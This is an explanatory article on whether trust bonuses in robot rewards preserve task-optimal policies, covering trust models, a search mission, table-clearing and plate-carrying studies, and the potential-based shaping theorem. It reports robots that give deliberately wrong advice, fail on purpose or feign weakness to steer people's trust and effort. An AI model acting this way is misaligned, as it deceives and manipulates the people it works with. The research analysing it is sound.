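# Whether trust-dependent reward terms preserve a robot's task-optimal policy

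## What is a trust bonus, and what would it mean to preserve the best policy for the task?

A trust bonus is a term that designers add to a robot's reward so that the robot gains or keeps the trust of the people it works with. The reward is the number that the robot's software is designed to maximise. Normally it consists of the task reward, which measures how well the human-robot team does its job. The trust bonus depends instead on how much the human trusts the robot, so the behaviour that maximises the sum of the two may not be the one that does the job best.

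In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) built a controller for a car that repeatedly has to merge in front of the same human driver. Its objective contains a trust term, which favours predictable, accommodating merges, and a competing influence term, which favours keeping the driver uncertain so that the driver yields. A hard limit on task cost, which covers collisions and the merge itself, applies throughout. Thirty people drove against three versions of the controller in a simulator, twenty merges each. The median trust rating was 5 on a seven-point scale with only the trust term active, and 2 with only the influence term. But drivers also learned that the trusted car would give way, and they pushed further ahead in the contested lane as the episodes went on. Whether a bonus can raise trust without also changing how the task goes, as it did here,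 is partly a mathematical question, and answering it requires some definitions.

### Rewards, policies and the best policy

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a machine can choose actions over time to collect reward. The designer sets the goal through the reward and leaves the method open, an idea that *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) treats as central to the field. At each step the robot is in a state, a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what comes next. The robot takes an action, and the world moves to a new state, often partly by chance. The robot then receives a reward for that step, and a negative reward is called a cost.

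A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. A store has room for two items, faces random demand, and pays for each order and for any mismatch between stock and demand. Over three rounds, the rule with the lowest average cost is to order one item when the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise. This rule gives an action for a full shelf too, even though a store that starts empty and follows it will never have one. They find the rule by working backwards, picking the best action in every state for the last round and then for each earlier round, including the expected cost of the rounds that follow.

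The horizon is the number of steps before everything stops. It can be finite, as in the store, or infinite. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later, so that over N steps the robot maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_N

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward at the fifteenth step counts for about 23% of the same reward at the first. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) offers a helpful way to picture this: it is as if, at every step, there were a chance of 1 − γ (here 10%) that rewards stop for good.

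An optimal policy is one that earns the highest expected total reward. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes that at least one exists when the states, actions and horizon are finite. There may be more than one, because different policies can tie. A policy is task-optimal if it is optimal for the task reward alone.

### Trust, reliance and the robot's estimate

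In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling, an intention or an act. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, use the first sense, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, whether machine or human, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour, such as letting the autopilot fly or putting on the helmet because the robot advised it. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. A person may trust a machine and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it is more trouble than it is worth.

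People sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

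The paper mills show why a designer might want a robot to maintain people's trust. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) give the usual argument in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*: trust governs how far the human relies on the robot, and so how effective the team is. That argument supports appropriate trust, whereas a bonus for more trust rewards an increase whether or not it is appropriate. In computer simulations of human-robot teams, Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, found the highest trust in the scenario with an unreliable robot, which also had the lowest task success, 33.4%. The simulation shows how high trust can accompany poor results, but its exact figures deserve little weight because it reproduced published effect sizes in only four of eight categories.

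In practice, a trust bonus usually rewards a high trust estimate, because the robot cannot observe a person's trust directly and has to estimate it from things it can observe. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), for instance, treats trust as a hidden state, either high or low, that affects whether a person lets the robot make a delivery or does it by hand. The person's choices then serve as evidence about that state. In the merging study, the trust term used the car's estimate of what the driver believed about the car's willingness to yield, and Mun and colleagues had to ask the drivers separately whether they trusted the car.

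### Trust as a tally of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple estimate that later work on trust bonuses has taken over. In this experience-based trust model, trust is a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a standard probability distribution on that interval. Two positive parameters give it its shape: α, which stands for accumulated good experience with the robot, and β, which stands for bad. The update has three parts:

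- after a success, α grows by a fixed amount w_s and β stays put;
- after a failure, β grows by a fixed amount w_f and α stays put;
- expected trust is α/(α + β).

Suppose w_s = 10 and w_f = 20, and that α starts at 100 and β at 50, so expected trust is 100/150, or about 0.67. If the robot succeeds, α rises to 110 and trust rises to 110/160, about 0.69. If it then fails, β rises to 70 and trust falls to 110/180, about 0.61. α and β would have the same final values if the failure had come first, because only the number of successes and failures matters.

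The larger weight on failure reflects what Guo and Yang found when they fitted the model to people. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports the same general pattern, in which trust rises quickly after a success and drops sharply after a failure. But whether a failure changes trust more than a success also depends on the current state. From the starting point above, a failure would lower trust by almost four times as much as a success would raise it. From α = 50 and β = 100, a success would raise trust slightly more than a failure would lower it.

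Guo and Yang also derive where trust settles if the robot succeeds with a constant probability r:

r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

For a robot that is right nine times in ten, the weights 10 and 20 give a long-run trust level of 0.82. If calibrated trust would be 0.9, a person who behaves exactly as the model describes will trust the robot somewhat too little, however long they work together.

Guo and Yang tested the trust estimate on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task with four drones, reporting their trust after every trial. Given a person's first ten reports and one in ten thereafter, the model's typical error was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, lower than that of two earlier models. It fit some participants poorly, including some whose trust fluctuated in ways it didn't capture and four who reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones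 did. The test also assumed that the robot's ability was constant and that each result was immediately known to be a success or a failure. The estimate is a reasonable basis for a planning model, but it is weak evidence of what a particular person thinks.

### The search mission

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, apply this model to a simulated reconnaissance mission. A person and a robot search 15 sites in a town, one at a time. Each site may hold a threat, with a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The team has rough intelligence about each site beforehand. The robot enters first, scans the site, forms a better estimate of the danger, and advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear. The person decides, enters, and finds out whether there was a threat.

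Gear takes time and a threat harms an unprotected person. Guo and colleagues give health loss a weight of 1 and time a weight of 0.2, which turns the four possible outcomes at a site into four costs:

| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | health 1, time 300: cost 61 | health 100, time 50: cost 110 |
| No threat | health 0, time 250: cost 50 | health 0, time 30: cost 6 |

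The task reward is the negative of the cost. The 2023 paper reuses these numbers but swaps the names "health" and "time" in its text. Only the 2021 labels fit the story, but the arithmetic is the same with either set.

The robot's advice counts as a success if it recommended gear and the person finds a threat, or if it recommended no gear and the person finds none. This holds whether or not the person followed the advice. Expected trust, α/(α + β), affects the mission because it is the probability that the person follows the next recommendation. When the person doesn't follow it, Guo and colleagues compare a reverse-psychology model, in which the person does the opposite of what the robot advises, with a disuse model, in which the person ignores the robot and decides alone. The planning discount factor is 0.9.

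Good advice can be unsuccessful in this sense. Suppose the person always follows the robot's recommendation, and the chance of a threat is d. Using the published costs, the average cost is 50 + 11d with gear and 6 + 104d without it. The two are equal at d = 44/93, about 0.473, and above that gear has the lower average cost. At a threat probability of 0.48, the robot should therefore recommend gear for the sake of the task, even though the gear will be unnecessary 52% of the time.

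### When a bonus preserves the policy

Guo and colleagues' 2021 trust bonus rewards the robot whenever its advice proves correct. The bonus at site k is 80/(1 + e^(0.5k)), which falls from about 30 at the first site to almost nothing at the fifteenth. Suppose a mission has one site and the person always complies. At a threat probability of 0.48, advising gear has an expected loss of 55.28 and an expected bonus of 14.50, while advising against it has an expected loss of 55.92 and an expected bonus of 15.71. The robot would recommend gear without the bonus, but advises against it once the bonus is included. The bonus raises the threat probability at which the robot switches to recommending gear from 0.473 to about 0.484.

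An added reward is policy-preserving if exactly the same policies are optimal with it as without it. The bonus just described is not policy-preserving. A flat bonus of 10 per site, regardless of what the robot does, is policy-preserving because it adds the same total to every policy, but it is useless for building trust. The question is whether a bonus can respond to trust and still be policy-preserving. One candidate is the potential-based form, which rewards the discounted change in a score assigned to each state.

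The definition concerns the whole set of optimal policies, which matters when policies tie. When the threat probability is exactly 44/93, either recommendation is task-optimal. A tiny bonus for correct advice breaks the tie in favour of recommending no gear. The performance loss (the expected task reward given up by following the policy that is optimal with the bonus) is still zero. But the bonus is not policy-preserving in the strict sense, because recommending gear is no longer optimal.

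Whether a reward term preserves the optimal policy is a separate question from how fast the robot learns. Reward shaping, the general name for adding such terms, began as a way to make machines learn faster, as Guo, Yang and Shi point out. A shaped reward may speed up or slow down a robot's search for a good policy without changing which policies are optimal. Proving that the optimal policies are unchanged also doesn't guarantee that a robot with limited training will find one.

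A task-optimal policy can still be a bad one. The task reward in the search mission penalises injury and lost time but not misleading the person, and a policy-preserving bonus would not correct that omission. If the task reward favours bad behaviour, the reward with the bonus will too.

A trust bonus can give the robot a motive for impression management: acting to change what the human believes about the robot without improving the result of the task. The one-site mission is a very small example. With the bonus, the robot gives the advice that is more likely to look right, which raises the team's expected cost by 0.64, and there is no later site where the extra trust could help. In a longer mission, the same choice might improve the overall result by making the person more willing to follow sound advice, and then it would be part of doing the task well. A robot can also try to influence trust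 without a bonus. Guo and colleagues call a robot "manipulative" when the task reward alone leads it to lower a distrustful person's trust further. That is objectionable for other reasons, but the robot does it because it improves the task result under the reverse-psychology assumption.

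## Does a robot that pursues only the task already manage the human's trust?

A robot that pursues only the task already manages the human's trust if it plans ahead with a model of how its actions change trust and how trust changes what the person does. In the search mission, the task reward has no term for trust, but it depends on whether the person wears gear at each site, and trust determines how likely the person is to follow the robot's recommendation. Trust therefore affects the reward at every later site. A robot that maximises task reward alone will raise or lower trust, depending on which increases the reward from later sites.

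This complicates the aim of preserving the task-optimal policy, because that policy may already involve misleading the person.

### One site, one distrustful person

At a site where the threat probability is 0.06, the published costs give an expected cost of 50 + 11 × 0.06 = 50.66 for wearing gear and 6 + 104 × 0.06 = 12.24 for going without. Correct advice here means recommending the option with the lower expected cost, which is "no gear" by a margin of 38.42.

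If t is expected trust, the expected costs under the reverse-psychology model are:

- if the robot advises no gear: 12.24t + 50.66(1 − t)
- if the robot advises gear: 50.66t + 12.24(1 − t)

The advantage of correct advice over wrong advice is (2t − 1) × 38.42, where t is trust. It is 12.81 when trust is 2/3, zero when trust is 0.5, and −12.81 when trust is 1/3. When trust is below 0.5, the task-optimal robot recommends heavy gear at a site that is almost certainly safe, because the person will probably do the opposite and walk in without it.

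So far the robot is only responding to trust. A second site gives it a reason to change trust. Suppose the second site has the same threat probability and the robot gives the best advice there. The expected cost of that site is

31.45 − 19.21 × |2t − 1|

which is highest when trust is 0.5 and falls by the same amount whether trust moves towards 1 or towards 0. What lowers the cost is a predictable person, and someone who always does the opposite is as predictable as someone who always complies.

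If the robot starts with α and β both at 100, trust is 0.5. A success would raise trust to 0.524, and a failure would lower it to 0.455, a larger change because a failure has twice the weight. Wrong advice at the first site does not raise the expected cost there, and it registers as a failure 94% of the time. With the discount factor of 0.9, the wrong advice lowers the expected cost of the second site by about 0.66. The task-optimal robot therefore gives wrong advice to an undecided person, and its only gain comes from lowering that person's trust.

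### The full mission, with and without a bonus

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they solved the whole 15-site mission. They used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning method in which the robot can't observe the person's trust directly and relies on a probability estimate of it. For each site, they mapped the best advice at every combination of α and β. Under the reverse-psychology model with no bonus, the map splits roughly along the line α = β. The robot gives correct advice on the trusting side and the opposite advice on the distrustful side. Before the last site, the boundary lies slightly inside the trusting region, for the reason the two-site example shows. This creates a feedback loop in which a distrusted robot gives advice that deepens the distrust.

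Guo and colleagues' remedy was the bonus for advice that proves right, which starts at about 30 and shrinks from site to site. The decay is meant to make the robot build trust early and concentrate on the mission later. At a threat probability of 0.06, counting only the loss and bonus at the site itself, wrong advice earns the robot more reward whenever trust is below 0.5 if there is no bonus. With the bonus, that threshold drops to about 0.15 at the first site, but it rises to 0.43 by the fifth and is practically 0.5 by the fifteenth, where the bonus is worth 0.04. In the full solution, Guo and colleagues likewise found that the bonus made the robot give correct advice in most states early on, but that the manipulation was still there at site 15.

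They then simulated 10,000 complete missions for each combination of conditions. The simulated person's initial trust was either 0.67 or 0.33. The robot's estimates of danger were either no more accurate than the prior intelligence or much more accurate. The robot planned for either a reverse-psychology person or a disusing one, and the simulated person could be either type, regardless of which one the robot had planned for. The table gives the average total task reward and final trust for an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33. Unlike the planner's objective, these totals are not discounted.

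| What the robot assumes | Bonus | Person does the opposite when distrustful | Person decides alone when distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | No | reward −768, trust 0.22 | reward −809, trust 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology | Yes | reward −833, trust 0.35 | reward −763, trust 0.35 |
| Disuse | No | reward −878, trust 0.48 | reward −711, trust 0.48 |
| Disuse | Yes | reward −877, trust 0.48 | reward −713, trust 0.48 |

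When the person actually follows the reverse-psychology model, the bonus lowers the task reward from −768 to −833 and raises final trust from 0.22 to 0.35, which is roughly where trust began. The loss of 65 points, about 8.5%, is too large to be noise, since the standard errors are below 1.5.

The final trust figures also show roughly how honest the robot was, because the trust model only counts successes and failures. Starting from α = 50 and β = 100, a final trust of 0.22 corresponds to correct advice at about 4 of the 15 sites, 0.35 to about 8, and 0.48 to about 11. An accurate robot that always names the likelier outcome should be right about three times in four, or at 11 sites. The bonus therefore moved the robot about halfway from systematically misleading advice to honest advice.

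With an initial trust of 0.67, the bonus hardly matters. The reward changes from −798 to −801, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and final trust rises from 0.60 to 0.63. Guo and colleagues say their bonus builds trust without a significant sacrifice in performance. That is fair for a robot that people already trust, but the low-trust result tests the bonus because the task-optimal policy is manipulative there, which gives the bonus behaviour to change.

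### How much depends on the assumed human

The manipulation disappears under the disuse model. In the simulation, a disusing person who decides alone wears gear with a probability equal to the threat level in the prior intelligence. The robot's advice doesn't affect that choice, so at the single site the advantage of correct advice is now t × 38.42, which is never negative. Wrong advice does damage if the person follows it and otherwise has no effect.

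A robot that considers later sites usually has more reason to give correct advice. If the prior intelligence puts the threat at 0.06, a person deciding alone has an expected cost of 14.55, compared with 12.24 for someone who follows the robot. If the intelligence wrongly puts it at 0.4, the expected cost of deciding alone is 27.61. Higher trust therefore lowers the expected cost at later sites, and correct advice tends to raise trust. The immediate and later benefits can conflict only when the recommendation with the lower immediate expected cost is less likely to prove right. With these costs, that happens only at threat probabilities between 0.473 and 0.5.

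But this result applies to a robot that takes its own estimate of danger as the truth. Guo and colleagues also tried a planner that treated the prior intelligence as the true threat level. That robot did better when the person ignored it, and states of low trust became more valuable than states of high trust. Disuse removes the incentive to reverse the advice at a single site, but it doesn't guarantee that a task-only robot will value trust.

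The simulations also show how much the robot loses by being wrong about the person. A robot that plans for reverse psychology scores −809 when a distrustful person instead decides alone, whereas assuming disuse would have scored −711. The opposite mistake lowers the score by about as much, from −768 to −878. The bonus raises the −809 to −763, and this protection against a cynical model that turns out to be false is perhaps the best argument for it.

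In this mission, however, guessing better how distrustful people will behave is a simpler protection than adding a bonus to compensate for a bad guess, and it is worth more. Suppose a designer thinks that some proportion of distrustful people will do the opposite of what the robot advises and the rest will decide alone. Using the averages in the table, planning for disuse earns the most task reward if that proportion is below about 47%, and planning for reverse psychology without a bonus earns the most if it is above. Planning for reverse psychology with the bonus is never the best of the three, and it leaves trust lower than planning for disuse does.

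The support that Guo and colleagues cite for the reverse-psychology model comes from interaction between people, and no person took part in their simulations. The model is also extreme. It implies that someone with no trust always does the opposite of what the robot recommends and never notices how informative the robot's bad advice has become. A distrustful person who behaved erratically would give the robot much less to exploit. The result is best read as showing that a task reward can produce manipulation, though the size of the effect depends on a behaviour that may be rare.

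### Building trust, and failing on purpose to reduce it

Experiments with people show a milder form of trust management that also needs no bonus. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm cleared a table holding three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team received 1 point if the robot successfully moved a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It received 0 if the robot dropped a bottle, −4 if it dropped the can and −9 if it broke the glass. If the person stepped in, the team received 0.

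Chen and colleagues fitted a model of trust and intervention to data from 76 online participants. They then compared a robot that planned with this model against one that ignored trust. Both robots maximised the same task reward and always succeeded, though the participants didn't know this in advance. The robot without the trust model went for the glass first, because it was worth the most, and nervous participants stopped it. The robot with the model cleared the bottles first and left the glass until last.

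In an online test with 201 people, the trust-aware robot earned significantly more reward, and participants intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. With a real robot and 20 people, interventions fell by 100% on the can and 71% on the glass. However, average trust followed a similar course in both groups. The trust-aware robot did better mainly because participants already had some trust in it by the time it reached for the glass. People who doubted the robot did the job themselves, so low trust appeared here as disuse.

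Because the robot never failed, maximising trust and maximising task reward led to similar behaviour, although the task-maximising robot earned significantly more reward in 10,000 simulated runs. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, separated the two goals by making the robot unreliable. They set it to fail on the glass 90% of the time and let it fail on purpose with any object.

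Letting this robot try the glass is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, while having the person take it is worth 0. The robot's expected reward is therefore higher if the person distrusts it by the time it reaches for the glass. In this scenario Chen and colleagues also cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3, so deliberately dropping all three gives up at most 0.9. That is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that the person leaves the glass to the robot by more than about 12 percentage points. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the reduction would have to be more than about 38 points.

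The task-maximising robot began with the can to test the person's trust. If the person let it continue, the robot inferred that trust was high, dropped the bottles on purpose, and then went for the glass. If the person stepped in, trust was already low enough that the robot did not need to drop the bottles on purpose. A robot that maximised trust instead went for the glass immediately, when trust was lowest and the person was most likely to stop it, which kept the person from seeing its probable failure.

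Over 10,000 simulated runs, the task-maximising robot averaged −1.33 and the trust-maximising robot −1.67. The difference is statistically clear but small compared with the variation between runs. It still shows that more trust can mean worse results, and that a task reward alone can make deliberate failure optimal. No study has tested a robot that drops bottles on purpose with human participants, so we don't know whether people would respond as the model predicts.

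### When the robot's reward differs from the person's

In the table-clearing task and the search mission, the robot and the person share one objective. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) studied what happens when their objectives differ and the person is unsure what the robot's objective is. They call a person "trusting" if the person assumes that the robot simply acts on its objective and doesn't choose its actions to influence anyone.

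In their example, a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't carry plates at the same time. Both earn 1 for every plate that ends up on the table. Each also receives a penalty every round equal to the square of the number of plates they carry, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. If the person knows the robot's penalty, the robot carries two plates in each round, earning 2.4 while the person earns 4.

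With a trusting person, the robot carries only one plate in the first round. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates in the second. The robot now earns 2.8, a gain of 0.4, and the person earns 2, a loss of 2. The table ends up with three plates instead of four.

A person who allows for the possibility of being misled can sometimes avoid the trick. If they start out fairly confident that carrying is only a small burden for the robot, the trick fails and the robot carries everything, but if they start with no idea, it still works. So uncertainty about the robot's objective, as well as trust, can leave a person open to the trick.

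The same kind of behaviour can help both the robot and the person. In simulations where the two push a table towards a goal, the robot first pulled the table the wrong way. This convinced the simulated person that the robot put little weight on the goal, so the person took over. Both had lower costs than under two alternative strategies. But when the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions in the way the robot's plan assumed, the false start could waste effort and the alternatives could do better.

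Losey and Sadigh also ran a small study in which ten people balanced a simulated pendulum with help from a robot whose objective included getting the person more involved. In half of the trials the robot helped throughout, and in the other half it began by unbalancing the pendulum. People contributed more in the trials with unbalancing, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They also misjudged the robot's goal. Asked whether it was to keep the pendulum upright, they gave an average rating of 3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for the helpful version, yet they felt that they understood the two versions about equally well. A therapist may want more involvement from a patient who needs to practise a movement, but in the plate example it only shifts work from the robot to the person.

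Repeated encounters can also lead a task-only robot to act in ways that lower people's trust. Mun and colleagues describe earlier controllers for self-driving cars that behaved unpredictably on purpose to keep other drivers yielding, and so lost those drivers' trust.

### Spending trust, and asking for help

A robot may also raise trust early so that it can use that trust later. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) consider a supervisor who can either watch a robot work or do something else. The supervisor's understanding of the task is out of date, so the robot's most efficient plan looks like a mistake. In each round, the robot can follow either the less efficient plan that the supervisor expects or the most efficient one, which the supervisor may interrupt. The supervisor watches more often when they trust the robot less.

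In most of the tests, the best policy was to follow the plan the human expects at the three lower levels of trust and switch to the efficient plan at the highest. In a simulated Mars rover mission starting at the lowest trust level, this policy had an expected value of −179.34, compared with −415.89 for always following the plan the human expects. The task reward alone makes the robot build trust, because the robot loses less reward when it works unwatched.

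Zahedi and colleagues then recruited 79 people to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. Participants earned points for catching errors and for doing other work while the robot managed alone. The combined cost of the robot's plans and the supervisor's time averaged 156 under the trust-aware policy and 3,170 when the robot always did the expected thing. The ratio depends heavily on the costs the researchers assigned to actions such as clearing rubble, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size. By the last round, trust was 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale under the trust-aware policy and 0.39 for a robot that always took the efficient route.

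At the highest trust level in the rover mission, the efficient but surprising plan is worthwhile because the supervisor watches only 24% of the time. The supervisor hasn't come to accept the plan, and in the model they still lose trust when they see it.

Asking for help is a less troubling way for a robot to respond to low trust. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot that collected groceries from shelves. The robot could try alone or ask the supervisor to take the controls, and the supervisor could interrupt an attempt that looked risky. A success by the robot earned 3 points, a request for help earned 1, an interruption earned 0 and a failure lost 4. The robot succeeded on its own 97% of the time in easy trials and 75% of the time in trials with obstacles.

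Using data from 33 participants, Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that people let the robot proceed in hard trials 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low. The estimated probability that asking for help in a hard trial turned low trust into high trust was 0.13, with a stated uncertainty of 0.17, which is at most weak evidence that asking raises trust. The estimated probability was much higher, 0.64, after a success in a hard trial.

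The computed policy asks for help in hard trials unless the robot puts the probability of high trust above about 0.73. The immediate rewards nearly explain this policy, even though it looks designed to build trust. An attempt that the person allows is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 on average. Once possible interruptions are included, trying alone is worth about 1.18 when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low, while asking is always worth 1. The two options are worth the same when the probability of high trust is about 0.73. To a close approximation, then, the robot is adapting to the person's current trust, and any increase in trust is a by-product.

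That by-product appeared in a second experiment, in which eighteen people worked with both this trust-aware policy and one that ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the other. Average trust on a questionnaire started at 44 and was 50.7 after the trust-aware robot and 44.9 after the other. Because the estimated effect of a single request is so uncertain, the higher trust may owe as much to people being spared failures and interruptions as to the robot asking for help.

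### Calibration or exploitation?

Chen and colleagues regard the deliberate failures as a way to calibrate trust, because the robot can't be relied on with the glass, an overtrusting person will let it break the glass, and a robot arm with no voice has few ways to warn them. They add that words may not be enough, since drivers ignore warnings about a driver-assistance system that has worked well for thousands of miles. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) takes a compatible view, arguing for "trust satisficing", which means aiming for as much trust as the situation requires, with a robot that monitors signs of trust and adjusts its behaviour as they change.

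Someone who watches the robot drop three bottles becomes properly cautious about the glass, but also wrongly concludes that the robot can't handle bottles. This counts as calibration only because the model represents trust as a single number for the whole robot, a simplification that Chen and colleagues list among their limitations. With separate trust for each kind of object, the robot would be correcting the person's belief about the glass by giving them a false one about bottles. Asking for help with a hard grocery item doesn't mislead the person, because the robot does fail at such items one time in four.

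A person can be misled and still be better off. In the search mission, the distrustful reverse-psychology person does better with the manipulative robot (−768) than with one that gives honest advice (−878), and the difference consists of that person's own injuries and the team's time. The person with the plates is plainly worse off, so "exploitation" fits that case well. It fits the search mission only if being misled is a harm in itself, or if the deception does other harm that the task reward leaves out.

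It probably does have such costs. Guo and colleagues expect that people would eventually stop using a robot that behaved this way, a loss that a 15-site mission doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't suspect a robot of deceiving them on purpose, but a robot that fails on purpose gives them a reason to. Both policies are optimal for models in which the person never finds out.

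The opposite error, too much trust, also depends on what the model includes. Zahedi and colleagues let their robot build complete trust because they assume it understands the task correctly, so nothing terrible happens when the supervisor looks away. Where that assumption is doubtful, they suggest giving the robot some uncertainty about its own model and a large penalty for failing unobserved. With a high enough penalty, the task-optimal policy itself would encourage less than complete trust.

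## Why can a potential-based trust bonus leave the best policy unchanged?

Over an unending task, a potential-based trust bonus adds the same total to every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best. The robot collects a reward when it raises the person's trust, but it then starts the next step from a higher potential, which the bonus formula subtracts. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved this result for any potential, so it covers trust as long as trust is part of the state. In the search mission, the state includes the tallies α and β, so any function of expected trust, α/(α + β), can serve as the potential.

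### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a task never ends, the discount factor γ is below 1, and the potential Φ is bounded, meaning its values stay between two fixed limits. If the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the task reward at every step from a state s to a next state s′, exactly the same policies are optimal with the bonus as without it. This holds for any task reward and however the robot's actions change the state.

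To prove it, call the states that the robot passes through s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The bonus at the first step is γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁). The bonus at the second is γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂), which counts γ times as much because it comes one step later. Over N steps the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [γ²Φ(s₃) − γΦ(s₂)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N+1) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N)]

The term γΦ(s₂) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, which is why mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. What remains is

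γᴺΦ(s_N+1) − Φ(s₁)

As N grows, γᴺ shrinks towards zero, and the first term shrinks with it because Φ is bounded. For example, if Φ is expected trust, which never exceeds 1, and γ is 0.9, the first term is below 0.006 after 50 steps. Over an unending task, the total bonus is therefore −Φ(s₁).

The robot has not yet acted in s₁, so no policy can affect Φ(s₁). Each policy's expected total is therefore its expected task reward minus the same number. Policies that tied still tie, and one that was 5 points worse than the best is still 5 points worse. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, adds that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

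Klassen also goes through a proof that works one state at a time. It starts from the Bellman equation, which relates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s to the value of the best action afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the task reward for the step, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

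Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus, and its solution is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). In each state, the bonus subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action, so the best action does not change.

### A short run of trust values

In the search mission, Guo and colleagues used weights of 10 for a success and 20 for a failure. This example uses the same weights and starts from α = 100 and β = 50. The potential is 100 times expected trust, so it begins at 66.67. If the robot's advice is right, then wrong, then right, the bonuses are as follows.

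| Site | Advice | Trust afterwards | Bonus | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.688 | −4.79 | −4.79 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.611 | −13.75 | −12.38 |
| 3 | right | 0.632 | −4.27 | −3.46 |

The total is about −20.6, matching the formula's 0.9³ × 63.16 − 66.67. All three bonuses are negative, even for good advice. For example, a success at the first site raises the potential by about 3%, but discounting takes off 10%. The bonus still depends on trust, since wrong advice at the first site would have made it −13.73 instead of −4.79.

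The total would have been the same if the wrong advice had come first and the right advice second and third, because trust would have ended at the same level. Three failures would have given about −32.0. After three sites, the better-trusted robot is therefore 11.3 points ahead, and the bonus appears to favour it.

But the run that is ahead also has a higher potential, so more is subtracted from its later bonuses. After N sites, the total bonuses of any two runs differ by at most 100 × 0.9ᴺ, which is about half a point at N = 50. The lead disappears in an unending mission, but some of it remains in a mission that ends.

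### Four ways to reward trust

Most trust bonuses don't cancel in this way. The differences are easiest to see if trust has only two levels, with a potential of 0 when trust is low and 10 when it is high. Suppose the person starts with high trust and the robot can do one of three things: keep it forever, lose it and regain it in alternate rounds, or lose it once and never regain it. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted bonus over an unending task is:

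| Bonus in each round | Keep trust | Lose and regain it | Lose it for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level: Φ(s′) | 100 | 47.4 | 0 |
| Gains only: Φ(s′) − Φ(s) if positive, otherwise 0 | 0 | 47.4 | 0 |
| Discounted difference: γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Plain difference: Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0 | −5.3 | −10 |

Only the discounted difference, which is the potential-based form, gives all three behaviours the same total.

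The **level bonus**, the most direct way to reward trust, adds the trust estimate, a number between 0 and 1, to the robot's reward in every round. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) used it in a simulation of the card game Cheat, in which a robot advises a teammate whether to accuse an opponent of cheating. The robot knows what the opponent has done, but the teammate doesn't know that it knows. The task reward is 0.1 for each card by which the team's position improves. An extra 0.1 of trust therefore adds as much reward as a one-card improvement, in every round that it lasts.

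The teammate judged the opponent correctly 74% of the time without the bonus and 68% with it. When trust was low, accuracy fell from 73% to 54%. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the robot putting trust ahead of team performance. We would expect this from a level bonus, but the robots learned from 8,000 recorded games in which the advice was random, so some of the difference could come from imperfect learning rather than a change in the optimal policy.

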